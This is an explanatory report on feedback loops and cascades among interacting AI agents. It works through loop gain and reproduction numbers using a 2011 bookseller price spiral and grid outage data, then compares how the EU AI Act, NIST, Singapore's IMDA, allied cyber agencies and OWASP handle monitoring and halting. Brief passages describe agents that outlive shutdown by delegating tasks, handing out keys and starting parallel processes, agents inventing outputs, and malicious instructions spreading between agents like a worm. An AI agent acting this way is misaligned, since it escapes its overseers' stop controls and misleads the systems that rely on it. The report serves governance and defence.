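# Feedback loops and cascading failures among interacting AI systems: what governance frameworks require and how to map, monitor and stop them

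## How AI systems come to form feedback loops and cascades

AI systems increasingly act on one another. A program that answers a company's staff may pass a request to a second program that books travel, and two shops' pricing programs may each set prices based on the other's. These arrangements can go wrong even when every system works as designed, because one system's output changes what the next one does. A feedback loop occurs when a change passes through the systems and returns to where it began, larger or smaller than before. In a cascade, problems spread outward as each failure causes the next, as when one power line trips and overloads its neighbours. Engineering, epidemiology and finance have studied both for decades, and most of the useful mathematics comes from those fields.

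### Agents, parts and links

An *AI agent* is a language model with software around it that lets it repeatedly plan a step, act through tools and observe the result. This definition follows *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which the Gradient Institute, an Australian research body, prepared for the Australian government. A model that summarises one document and stops is not an agent in this sense, because it does not repeat this cycle.

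Agents are only some of the parts that can fail. A *part* is anything an organisation could list, such as a model, a dataset, a device, a software component or a credential (the key, token or certificate that lets software prove its identity and use a service). A *link* is any channel through which one part changes what another does. Some links are obvious, like a message from one agent to another or a file that both can edit. Others arise without anyone designing them. If one program's sales move a market price and another program reads that price, the two are linked even if they never communicate directly.

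The links between AI systems deserve separate attention because a system can work as intended locally while contributing to serious harm across the whole network. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, describe this as the central difficulty of what they call network effects, and they expect it to grow as AI systems take over roles that people used to fill. Software is easy to copy, so the networks can get much larger. It also acts quickly, so people have less time to notice a disturbance before it spreads. A general-purpose agent can deal with almost anything that accepts text, so it may have many more links than the clerk or single-purpose program it replaces. The links can also change without anyone deciding to change them, for example when a model developer's update connects or disconnects many downstream applications.

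### Three routes from one system to another

The easiest route to see is direct messaging, where one agent passes its output to another, which treats it as reliable. Errors can then accumulate without any attacker. When Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5, a long-superseded model, rewrite news articles repeatedly, its accuracy on factual questions about them fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite.

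Shared dependencies can link AI systems that exchange no messages. Training a leading model costs so much that few organisations can do it, and Hammond and colleagues point out that a great many agents may therefore run on a handful of similar models with the same blind spots. Agents may also share a dataset, a credential or a tool server (a program that offers agents some function, such as translation or a feed of market data). Reid and colleagues describe a popular community-run tool server whose operator does not know which agents will connect. The agents do not interact with each other, but a fault on the server reaches all of them. A shared dependency can do harm in two ways. It can break and take its users down together, or it can act as a carrier, passing something harmful from one user to others, such as a bad entry in a shared registry of tools.

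The last route is through a shared environment, such as a market, a reservoir or a pool of computing time. Reid and colleagues give the example of a firm whose agents share a daily allowance of calls to a paid service. Each agent does best at its own task by calling freely, so the allowance runs out by noon and all of them stall, including those that made few calls. No agent has made a mistake. Predictions can also act through the environment. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) cites programs that forecast house prices. Buyers and sellers act on the forecasts, which moves prices, and the new prices go into the next round of forecasts.

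Kolt and colleagues see a similar loop in training data: models write text that ends up on the public internet and then in the training sets of later models, where errors might compound. How much this matters is disputed. Kolt and colleagues say that training on machine-made data degrades models only "in some circumstances", and they note that such data was central to building some reasoning models. Hammond and colleagues mention early work suggesting that the worry is overblown. The loop exists, but none of this work has settled whether errors grow or shrink as they pass through it, which is the main question for any feedback loop.

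### A feedback loop with numbers

A *feedback loop* is a closed chain of links through which a part's output later changes its own input. The *loop gain* is the factor by which each trip round the loop multiplies a disturbance. A case from 2011 shows how to calculate it. The example is useful partly because it involved two pricing programs far simpler than any AI agent, so nothing in it depends on sophisticated software.

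In spring 2011, a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on fruit-fly development, on Amazon. Used copies started at $35.54, but the two new copies cost more than a million dollars each. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) recounts how Eisen worked out the sellers' pricing rules by checking the page every day. Once a day, a seller named profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of a rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

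Applying the two rules to the first price he saw gives this sequence:

| Event | profnath | bordeebook |
|---|---|---|
| First sighting | $1,730,046 | $2,198,177 |
| profnath reprices | $2,194,440 | $2,198,177 |
| bordeebook reprices | $2,194,440 | $2,788,232 |
| profnath reprices | $2,783,492 | $2,788,232 |
| bordeebook reprices | $2,783,492 | $3,536,674 |

Eisen's own observations fit this pattern. The day after the first sighting, both prices were near $2.8 million and within $5,000 of each other. By that evening, bordeebook was asking $3,536,675.57, less than two dollars from the calculated figure.

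The loop gain is the product of the two factors, 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, so each full round raised the price by 27%. At that rate, the price doubled about every 2.9 rounds (ln 2 / ln 1.268). After eight more rounds, it peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April.

Each rule made sense by itself, and an inspector looking at either program alone would have found an ordinary, defensible pricing policy. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than every other seller. Eisen guesses that bordeebook had no copy and planned to buy one from a competitor if an order came in, so it needed a margin over the competitor's price. Its long record of good customer ratings might still attract a buyer. The gain depends on both rules together, because each round multiplies the price by the product of their two factors. If two sellers both used profnath's rule, that product would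 be 0.9983 × 0.9983, or 0.9966, and the price would fall by about a third of a percent a round until it reached whatever floor the owners had set. Bordeebook's rule would not have driven prices up against any rival that undercut it by more than 21%.

This kind of growth is also easy to miss early on. If bordeebook had started at $134.97, the price it fell back to after the episode, it would have taken 51 rounds, or about seven weeks, to reach the peak. At the end of the first week the book would have cost around $700, which is high for a monograph but unlikely to attract attention.

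On 19 April profnath cut its price to $106.23. Bordeebook followed to $134.97, which is 1.27059 times as much, so its rule was evidently still running. The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* (2011) reported a week later that profnath had dropped out of the contest, while bordeebook was asking $956.98 for a used copy that another large seller offered in better condition for $197.67. From the outside, the spiral appears to have stopped because somebody broke one of the two links between the sellers' prices, and there was no visible sign that bordeebook had repaired its rule.

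Loops can also *damp* a disturbance. Suppose two sellers each set a price halfway between the rival's current price and their own costs plus a margin. If one makes a $10 error, the other's price moves by $5, which in turn moves the first seller's price by $2.50. The gain is 0.25, and the error is almost gone after three or four rounds. Such loops are very common and mostly welcome. An agent is itself one, since it observes the result of each action and corrects the next. A policy of removing all loops would therefore remove much of what makes the systems work.

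The gain can also be negative, which means a push in one direction comes back as a push in the other. Suppose agents send their work to whichever of two computing services was less busy a minute ago. If one service has 100 jobs too many and the agents' response leaves it 50 short, the gain is −0.5 and the load settles (100, −50, 25). If more agents respond and the same surplus leaves the service 150 short, the gain is −1.5 and the swings widen (100, −150, 225). A disturbance grows when the absolute value of the gain is above 1 and dies away when it is below 1. Reid and colleagues sketch widening swings in an insurance or energy market, where shoppers' agents all switch to the cheapest provider, which then raises its price, so they all move to the next.

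Real loops rarely have two fixed multipliers. Agents that learn change their own rules, and the gain changes with them. Hammond and colleagues describe the possible results as destabilising dynamics. These include cycles that never settle, chaotic paths that depend on tiny differences at the start, and abrupt shifts when a setting crosses a threshold. Most of their evidence comes from small, abstract games with simple learning programs, and they know of no chaotic dynamics in leading AI systems. Their point about speed is better supported because it follows from arithmetic. The gain gives the growth per round, and the harm depends on how many rounds happen before a person steps in. The booksellers' loop ran once a day. At one round a second, the price would have climbed from $135 to $23.7 million in 51 seconds. This sort of pace set apart the 2010 flash crash in American share prices.

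### A cascade with numbers

A *cascade* is a failure that causes further failures in parts linked to the first. The *reproduction number*, R, is the average number of further failures that one failure directly causes, and it is the counterpart for cascades of loop gain. The idea comes from the study of infectious disease. One failure causes R more on average, and each of those causes R more, so the expected total, including the original, is 1 + R + R² + R³ + … When R is below 1, the sum is 1/(1 − R). *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* (Arinaminpathy and McLean, 2009) gives the same formula for the mean size of an outbreak.

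The formula gives an average of 2 failures in all at R = 0.5, 10 at 0.9, and 20 at 0.95. Because the total rises slowly at first and then steeply as R approaches 1, a few extra links that make little difference to a system with a low R can double the damage in one whose R is already close to 1. Cascades also vary widely in size. At 0.9, most stop after one or two failures but a few run into the hundreds, so some months without a large cascade are weak evidence that R is low.

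When R is above 1, a cascade can spread through the whole population, but chance may still stop it in the first few steps. In Arinaminpathy and McLean's model, the probability of this is 1/Rⁿ, where n is the number of initial failures. With R = 2, a cascade that starts with one failure has a 1 in 2 chance of stopping early, and one that starts with three has a 1 in 8 chance. A cascade that does spread eventually stops growing because too few parts are left that have not yet failed.

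In *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data*, Dobson, Carrington and colleagues (2017) measured cascades in an electricity grid using 14 years of records from a large North American utility, covering 10,942 automatic line outages. They grouped outages less than an hour apart into one cascade, then split each cascade into generations wherever the gap between outages was longer than a minute. Of the resulting 6,687 cascades, 84% stopped at the first generation. On average, each outage led to 0.28 more, so each initial outage resulted in about 1.4 outages in total, including itself. Leaving out the many short cascades, as a study of only famous blackouts would, makes the grid look far more fragile than it is.

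A single R works when the parts are much alike. Agents and tool servers are not, because a failing agent may disrupt one other agent while a failing server disrupts hundreds. When the parts differ, engineers use a table that gives, for each kind of part, how many failures it causes in every other kind. According to *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014), the table's largest eigenvalue, a single number calculated from all its entries, then plays the role of R.

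Suppose a failing agent causes on average 0.2 failures in other agents and 0.1 in servers, and a failing server brings down three agents and no servers. (The figures are invented.) The eigenvalue is 0.66, and cascades die out. If each failing agent instead causes 0.3 server failures, the eigenvalue is 1.05 and a cascade can keep going, even though an agent's failure still leads directly to only half a failure on average. The danger is that agents bring down servers, which then bring down more agents, and someone who studied the agents alone would not see it. Kolt and colleagues mention a physical version, in which power cuts take down parts of the internet and the loss of the internet causes more power cuts.

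### Common causes, and why the remedies differ

Bad weather complicates the figures from the grid. Dobson and colleagues found an R of 0.55 for cascades in which at least one outage had a weather-related cause, and 0.13 for the rest. The difference may mean that storms make failures spread more easily. But storms also knock down unrelated lines, and Dobson and colleagues warn that a method that groups outages by time alone counts these as one cascade. When several parts fail together because they depend on the same thing or are exposed to the same conditions, and not because one made another fail, this is a *common-cause failure*.

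The same confusion could arise with AI systems. Suppose twenty agents produce nonsense within a minute. One bad output may have passed from each agent to the next, or all twenty may call a model that its supplier changed that morning. The logs could look much alike in both cases, but the two causes need quite different repairs.

Reid and colleagues give an example of a cascade in which a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in a plain sentence that leaves out the departure city and the class of travel. The booking agent fills the gaps with what is usual for the firm's travellers and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. The remedy is to change how the chatbot passes requests to the booking agent. If the chatbot has to fill in a form, empty fields stop the booking until somebody supplies the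 missing details.

A form does not prevent errors that have a common cause. Suppose a firm has three agents vote on whether an insurance claim is valid, expecting three to be more reliable than one, but runs them all on the same model. They may all make the same mistake, each in a properly completed form. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Those were different models, so using a second supplier helps less than one would hope. The remedy still has to be different models, different data, or a check that does not rely on a model.

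Structured handoffs and a variety of models would not have stopped the booksellers' price spiral. Their prices were well-formed numbers, accurately read, and their programs already followed different rules. The spiral depended on that difference, since two copies of profnath's rule would have slowly lowered the price. Stopping a loop requires lowering its gain or interrupting it. A price ceiling in either program would have been enough, as would a circuit breaker, which is an automatic rule that slows or halts activity when a measured quantity passes a limit. Reid and colleagues recommend compulsory delays and circuit breakers for loops between agents in markets, and reserve structured handoffs and a variety of models for errors that pass along a chain.

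Actual incidents can combine these types. In the market where shoppers' agents all switch to the cheapest provider, the agents move together because they run on similar models and read the same signal, which is a common cause. Their joint movement then drives a loop. Variety among the agents would weaken the joint movement and a delay would slow the response, so a regulator might well want both. It helps to know which measure addresses which problem, because a firm that has bought a second model may otherwise believe that it has dealt with its loops.

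### How much AI agents interact today

In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues described systems of several advanced agents as still relatively rare. The most useful later account, published by Reid and colleagues in August 2026, draws on conversations with people at online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups that sell agents. It is a snapshot of selected companies and gives no rates, so it supports little beyond statements about what is typical.

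Firms had several agents but rarely designed them to work together. Staff used agents for coding, research and scheduling, where a person or an automatic test could check the output. Agents that dealt with customers had narrow jobs, such as extracting facts from submitted documents or answering questions from a handbook. In some cases, a router agent passed each customer query to a specialist agent. Often only one agent was active at a time and the router passed on the full original query, which leaves little room for misunderstanding. Coding tools were the main exception, since they start several worker agents at once on different parts of a task.

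Agents also came into contact by accident. Those working for different people in the same firm met in shared documents, calendars and codebases. Members of the public had begun to send agents, such as the open-source OpenClaw and Hermes, to use services that firms had built for human customers. These agents did not need approval from a risk department. Reid and colleagues warn that a firm may believe it governs every agent in a system when a customer or supplier has connected another without telling it.

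Other figures suggest that the environment around firms is changing faster than the firms themselves. Mastercard began letting agents pay for purchases in Australia in January 2026. MCP is a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and the UK's AI Security Institute found signs of AI authorship in 6% of public MCP servers in early 2025 and in 62% a year later. Moltbook, a social network for agents, had more than 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could trace them to only about 17,000 people. That is nearly 90 agents per person, so the headline number overstates how many independent actors there were, and many of the agents probably shared an owner, a set-up and a model.

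A firm that wants to know its exposure will have trouble finding all of these links. Engineers asked which agents they have connected will name the coding tools and the router. They have no particular reason to think of the shared calendar, or of a customer who may be an AI agent because it sends forty neatly phrased questions at a time at three in the morning.

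## What laws, standards and guidance say about interactions between AI systems

This section compares the main laws, standards and guidance on whether they require anyone to record the links between AI systems, analyse feedback loops and cascades before use, monitor interactions in operation, and be able to halt them. Of the texts that cover these interactions in any detail, only the European Union's AI Act creates legal duties, and most of those do not apply until December 2027 or later. The advice that governments and researchers published in 2026 goes further, especially on monitoring and halting, but it offers few methods for finding a loop and almost no figures for deciding when one is dangerous.

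The AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes its heaviest duties on *high-risk* systems, such as those that sort job applicants or help run critical infrastructure. Developers of general-purpose models can sign an accompanying voluntary code of practice to show that they meet their own duties under the Act. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Nada Madkour, Jessica Newman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, extended the framework to agents in their *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile* in February 2026. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) summarises the profile at length.

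Regulators and security specialists have also issued guidance. In May, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) issued version 1.5 of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). A few weeks earlier, the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026). OWASP, a non-profit body that catalogues software weaknesses, lists cascading failures as ASI08 in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026.

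| Text | Status | Record links? | Analyse loops and cascades before use? | Monitor interactions? | Be able to halt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Law; most duties apply from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, in each supplier's technical file | Partly: loops in systems that keep learning, and foreseeable interactions | Yes, "where relevant" | Yes, system by system |
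| EU code for general-purpose models | Voluntary way to show compliance with the law | No | Only as one source of risk among many | The model only | Developer restricts or withdraws the model |
| NIST framework | Voluntary | Systems and components, not links | General risk analysis | Systems and components | Yes, system by system |
| Berkeley profile | Voluntary | Yes, in risk mapping and activity logs | Yes, with tests of several agents together | Yes | Yes, in part or completely |
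| IMDA framework | Voluntary | Yes, with a catalogue of agents and tracing of data | Yes, with tests of agents together | Yes | Yes, with a fallback |
| Allied cyber guidance | Voluntary | Yes, with a registry and a joint log | Yes, with a named method | Yes | Yes, with isolation and rollback |
| OWASP ASI08 | Voluntary | Logs of messages between agents | Yes, by replaying recorded actions | Yes | Yes, with circuit breakers |

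In the last five rows, "yes" means that the step is recommended but not required by law. However, National Law Review's *U.S. and Allies Release "Careful Adoption" Guidance for Agentic AI* (2026) predicts that the allied guidance will influence what counts as reasonable care, which would matter to a firm whose agents had caused somebody a loss.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act explicitly addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Providers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must address any such loop with appropriate measures. Suppose a hiring tool ranks applicants and retrains every quarter on the job performance of those hired. It gets no data on how the applicants it ranked low would have performed, so nothing corrects an early bias against, for example,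 people with career breaks.

Article 15(4) does not cover the booksellers' price spiral, because retail pricing is not among the Act's high-risk uses, both programs applied fixed multipliers without learning, and the resulting price of $23.7 million for a book about flies was absurd but not biased. It is less clear whether the article applies to language-model agents that keep notes from one task to the next. The notes change how an agent behaves while its model stays the same, and the Act has no definition of continued learning that would settle the question.

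The article also requires all high-risk systems, whether or not they learn, to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from interaction with other systems. If suppliers comply, each high-risk system becomes less likely to fail when another system does, which lowers the reproduction number. But the rule does not bind the other systems that high-risk systems interact with, most of which are ordinary software or agents outside the high-risk category.

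Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to assess the risks of intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse. The Act defines such misuse to include uses that may result from foreseeable interaction with other systems, "including other AI systems". A supplier that knows its customers will connect a scheduling agent must therefore include that agent in its assessment. The Act does not specify how many steps down a chain of systems the supplier must look, and Article 9 does not mention cascades.

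Annex IV comes closest to requiring a record of links between systems. The supplier's technical file must describe, where applicable, how the system interacts with outside hardware and software, including other AI systems, and how its own software components feed into one another. If a hospital buys high-risk systems from six suppliers, there will be six files, each written from one supplier's point of view, and the Act does not require anyone to combine them. The files are also unlikely to include links that run through a shared queue or budget inside the hospital, because no supplier would know about them.

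Once a system is in use, Article 72(2) requires its supplier to collect and analyse data on its performance and, "where relevant", to analyse its interaction with other AI systems. This is the most direct legal duty on interactions in any of these texts, but it is very loose, because the Act doesn't define when the analysis is relevant or what it should contain. The duty also falls on the supplier, although the customer is better placed to see which other agents share its documents and queues. A supplier can narrow this gap by telling customers in its instructions which interactions to watch, since customers must follow those instructions when monitoring a high-risk system.

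Article 14 sets a firmer rule on halting. It requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that a person can use a stop button or something similar to bring them to a halt in a safe state. "Safe state" here refers only to the system being stopped, even though stopping it can affect others. For example, if two computing services share a load, stopping one sends all its work to the other.

### When the duties apply

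The European Union postponed most of these duties in July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm summary, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act. For AI built into products such as lifts and toys, the date is 2 August 2028, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*. The amendments have been in force since 27 July 2026. They also simplify documentation for small and medium-sized firms and for somewhat larger ones, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, so the record of links that Annex IV calls for may be less detailed where the supplier is small.

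The delay may not apply to Article 72, which requires monitoring after sale. The postponement that Cuatrecasas describes covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, Articles 9, 14 and 15, and the documentation duty. Article 72 is in a later chapter. A regulatory tracker, Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems*, lists Article 72 and the Article 73 duty to report serious incidents as applicable since 2 August 2026 to one group of AI systems in regulated products. If that is right, suppliers in this group must already monitor whether their systems continue to meet requirements that will not bind them until August 2028. It is unclear what a regulator could ask them to show before then.

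The delay arose because lawmakers wrote the duties in general terms and relied on technical standards to supply the solutions. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) acknowledges in its opening recitals that the standards are late and that this has made compliance more burdensome than lawmakers expected. A supplier therefore has an obligation under Article 15(4) but no official method for testing for a feedback loop.

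The code of practice for general-purpose models fills little of this gap. Its safety chapter applies to developers of the most capable models and concentrates on four dangers: cyberattack, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It lists interactions with other AI models and systems among many sources of risk that developers should consider. A developer could follow the code and still know nothing about the calendars and markets where copies of its model interact. The code is more useful against common-cause failures, because only the developer can restrict or withdraw a faulty model for every application built on it.

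### NIST's framework and what Berkeley added to it

NIST divides AI risk management into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. It recommends that organisations keep an inventory of their AI systems, map the risks of all components including third-party software and data, monitor systems and components in production, and have a way to deactivate a system that behaves outside its intended use. It also lists damage to the financial system, supply chains and "interrelated systems" among the harms AI can do, but it does not set out how to trace the spread of harm from one system to the next.

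People who have tried to build on the framework report the same limitation. *AAGATE* (2025), which proposes a platform for controlling agents, describes NIST's framework as the "what" and "why" of governance without specific technical instructions. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) makes a similar point about how delegation, checks and audit records fit together while a system is running. Both papers propose their own software designs to fill the gap, which gives them a reason to stress it. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (2026) compares a range of standards and rates NIST's coverage of conflicts between agents as indirect, because it works through general processes. That rating seems fair, and the gap is understandable because NIST wrote the framework for any organisation and any use of AI, at a time when few firms had agents.

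In January 2026, NIST asked the public for information on securing AI agents, and in February it announced an initiative on agent standards. That spring it also released a report on monitoring AI, which the National Law Review article describes as a guide to gaps, barriers and open questions. This work is preparatory, and a firm that says it "follows NIST" has not committed to testing how its agents interact.

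According to PPC Land, Madkour and colleagues want testers to prioritize the multi-stage effects of agents acting together, because an agent that looks safe alone may contribute to harm when it acts with others. They suggest comparing a group of agents with individual agents that each do a separate piece of the same task. If four agents make more errors together than when they work on separate pieces, the difference must come from how they interact or how they divide the work. They also recommend simulating partial failures, resource shortages and sudden changes in the environment. A firm could run these experiments now. The comparison would show that some interaction does harm, but the firm would still have to find out which one.

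PPC Land often writes that the profile "mandates" or "requires" a step, but the profile is voluntary guidance from a university centre and has no official standing with NIST. PPC Land's account lists feedback loops under discrimination and toxic content, where they amplify bias, a concern close to that behind Article 15(4). It lists cascades under misinformation, when one agent reuses another's error, and under security, when malicious instructions spread between agents like a computer worm. A firm that works through the risks by category could cover all of these and still not ask about prices, queues or shared budgets.

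For systems in operation, Madkour and colleagues recommend automatically logging agents' interactions with systems, tools and data sources, and separating agent traffic from other traffic so that failures do not spread. Crossing a risk threshold should trigger an automatic shutdown, partial or complete depending on severity, and the organisation should investigate the root cause before restarting. They acknowledge that techniques for measuring emergent behaviour remain underdeveloped.

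### More specific advice from Singapore, the cyber agencies and OWASP

IMDA added a section on systemic and multi-agent risks in version 1.5. Its list of these risks draws on work by the Gradient Institute (2025), which sums up the problem as "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". In IMDA's example of a cascade, an agent invents a stock figure and later steps order far too much or far too little. IMDA also describes a customer-service agent that grants refunds to settle complaints while a revenue-protection agent blocks them. It says researchers are still studying how far multi-agent systems create new kinds of risk.

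IMDA is more specific than NIST about what to do. It recommends that firms issue all agent identities from one central system, treat feedback loops as a factor that raises a project's risk, and test agents separately and together, including how the others behave when an attacker compromises one. It also lists model updates as one trigger for a review, which would help when a supplier's update makes many agents fail at once, provided the supplier announces the change.

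For mapping, IMDA suggests *taint tracing*, a security technique that follows untrusted data through every workflow it can enter. This suits a malicious instruction hidden in a web page, but it would probably miss the booksellers' loop, in which each program read a genuine price from a genuine listing, unless one of the sellers treated a rival's prices as untrusted. Searching the framework for "feedback loop" doesn't help much, because IMDA mostly uses the term for practices it approves of, such as feeding monitoring results back into training data.

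IMDA also recommends logging exchanges between agents and setting alerts for signs such as too many repeated tool calls. A serious alert might halt the agent until a person has looked at it, and a catastrophic failure might call for termination and a fallback. Firms choose the thresholds. The framework's clearest limit on a loop is in a case study of Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company that built an agent to fill in security questionnaires and revise its answers in response to automatic criticism. The system ends the attempt if an answer has not passed after three rounds, a rule that works even if nobody knows the loop gain.

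The allied cyber agencies describe a failure that no single bug explains, in which a loop sets off a cascade. In their example, a small flaw in coordination makes planning, retrieval and execution agents replan repeatedly and hand one another vague tasks until the traffic strains the system. Services begin to fail, so some agents invent outputs and others accept them. One agent then picks a malicious outside tool, whose instructions compromise another agent.

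Their guidance contains more than a hundred recommendations. Several concern interactions directly:

- a trusted registry of agents, which staff regularly compare with the agents that are in fact running
- a unified log of all exchanges between agents
- *red teaming*, in which friendly testers attack several agents at once, and *chaos testing*, in which they break parts deliberately
- monitoring that can raise an alert or pause an agent
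- limits on resources, isolation of high-risk agents, and a way to roll back to an earlier version

The agencies also point to software bills of materials for outside components, which list the components but not how they affect one another.

The agencies go further on method than the other texts do. They call component-level analysis insufficient and recommend an established alternative, System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts who use STPA start from the losses they want to avoid and draw a diagram of who or what controls each process and what feedback the controller gets. They then look for commands that would be dangerous if given, missing, badly timed or applied for too long. Control and feedback together form a loop, so the diagram makes loops visible. But the recommendation appears in a closing chapter on future risks, addressed to security practitioners and researchers,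 so operators who read only the chapters on deploying and running agents will miss it.

The agencies also suggest that several agents approve actions of moderate importance and that redundant agents check one another's outputs. They do not say that these agents should run on different models, which leaves such checks open to common-cause failures. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks. This limits the damage, but a component's risk depends partly on what it is connected to. In one of the agencies' own scenarios, an attacker who compromises a low-risk tool gains a procurement agent's power to change contracts and approve payments.

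OWASP's entry ASI08 is unusually practical and has the narrowest subject, which is how a fault spreads and grows, whatever started it. Its warning signs include agents stuck in retry loops and a single bad decision that triggers many tasks at once. The recommended defences include rate limits and circuit breakers between the agents that plan and those that act. OWASP also recommends replaying recorded agent actions in an isolated copy of the live environment before giving agents more freedom, to see whether the same sequence would cause a cascade. This test gives a pass or fail result, though the organisation must set its own limit on acceptable damage. A replay cannot show how a rival's pricing agent would have responded to a different price, so it suits cascades inside one organisation better than loops through a market.

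### Do these texts still check one system at a time?

The AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, rights and society "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain". A recital also mentions an event that sets off a chain reaction affecting an entire city, so the drafters had clearly considered that harm can spread. Kolt and colleagues argue that the Act overlooks cascades, but they quote the definition without the words about propagation. They are right in a narrower sense, because the definition concerns the capabilities of large general-purpose models, and the value chain runs from such a model to the products built on it. The definition therefore fits a defect that many products inherit much better than a failure that jumps between agents from different developers, or a loop between them.

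Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* makes a similar criticism of the Berkeley profile. Madkour and colleagues acknowledge that existing frameworks focus on models and may be insufficient for agents, but the commentary argues that they repeat this mistake. Its best example is shutdown. By the time somebody stops an agent, it may have delegated tasks to other agents, distributed access keys and started parallel processes, all of which remain after it stops. This objection is sound and applies at least as strongly to the stop button in Article 14.

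The commentary is less convincing on oversight. Madkour and colleagues suggest bringing in a person after a set number of calls to other services or a set time without supervision. The commentary replies that the important decisions will have been made by then. That may be true of a single irreversible payment, but a check can still limit the damage from a growing loop. Ten rounds of the booksellers' loop multiply a price by about 11, and fifty rounds by more than 140,000, so a check after ten rounds would be well worth having. The charge of repeating a model-centred approach also seems hard to reconcile with the tests of agents in groups that PPC Land reports. It may be relevant that the commentary's author recommends his own catalogue of 48 controls as the remedy. The commentary gives no thresholds for those controls either.

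One defence of the existing texts is that general risk-management duties already cover interactions between AI systems. The allied agencies take roughly this view. They want organisations to handle agents within their established cybersecurity frameworks, since AI systems are software on networks and face many of the same threats. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that organisations can extend NIST's framework and ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, to decisions that involve several actors, which would avoid a duplicate set of controls. Even Kolt and colleagues see advantages in open-ended standards, because detailed rules cannot anticipate every contingency in a complex system, and they credit the AI Act's record-keeping and monitoring duties with giving regulators useful information. But they expect regulators to still struggle to decide what that information means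 and when to act on it.

The reply is persuasive for a single organisation. In the misbooked flight case, one firm ran both agents and could read both sets of logs, so a competent risk assessment ought to find the problem under any of these texts, whether or not they mention cascades. But risk registers usually have one line per system, and a duty to manage "all foreseeable risks" does not by itself make anyone add entries for the links between systems. Explicit advice to log exchanges and test agents together is therefore still useful.

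A general duty is weaker when the linked systems belong to different organisations. Reid and colleagues warn that failures can emerge between agents, beyond the reach of any single organisation's controls. If the law had required both booksellers to assess their pricing programs thoroughly, each could have filed an honest report, but neither report would have included the loop gain. The duty might still have helped if it had led one of them to set a price ceiling.

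## Listing the models, datasets, devices, credentials and software

An inventory lists an organisation's models, datasets, devices, credentials and software, with their owners, versions and permissions. It has to come first, because nobody can trace the connections of an unlisted agent or revoke a forgotten key. The main difficulty is that no single framework specifies all the fields an inventory needs. Government guidance published in 2026 covers models, datasets and software in some detail but has almost nothing on individual credentials. The best field lists for credentials come from identity management, a separate discipline.

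### Bills of materials

A *software bill of materials* (SBOM) lists a program's components, the components inside those, and so on. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from 13 other countries updated the general guidance on SBOMs in July 2026. Under CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), a supplier should give each component's name, producer, version and licence, identifiers for looking it up in public databases of known flaws, and the other components it includes. The supplier should also give a *hash*, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if the file changes.

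CISA wants the list to cover every component, including those nested inside other components. A firm can find a faulty component using an incomplete list, but it needs a complete one to rule out having that component. Suppliers should also mark each gap as unknown or withheld, so that a buyer knows whether it can bargain for the missing information or must plan around the risk of not having it.

According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026), CISA held in 2023 that these lists should include AI models and the data they depend on. Yet CISA's July guidance adds no fields for AI, and it lets suppliers leave out files that are not code, which could include a training dataset. For AI, it refers readers to a longer list that the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published in May.

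The G7 list has fields for a model's producer, version, date, hash, training methods and predecessor, which is the model the developer adapted. For a dataset, the fields cover its origin, collection method, hash, the sensitivity of its contents and any older dataset it derives from. Datasets have no version field, so the hash has to identify the version. The list also has a field for how data flows between components, including outside services and the protocols agents use to communicate. This is a start on recording links, but a short prose description would be enough to fill the field.

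The G7 guidance is voluntary, and ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from the French cybersecurity agency, says it is expected to change as the technology does. The working group considered a field for how much a system decides by itself, which it thought could help in judging the damage from a compromise, but left it out. The guidance also has no fields for individual credentials, their expiry dates, or the person responsible for the system inside the firm that uses it. The buyer has to add the responsible person, because the supplier usually writes the bill of materials before the sale and cannot know who will look after the product.

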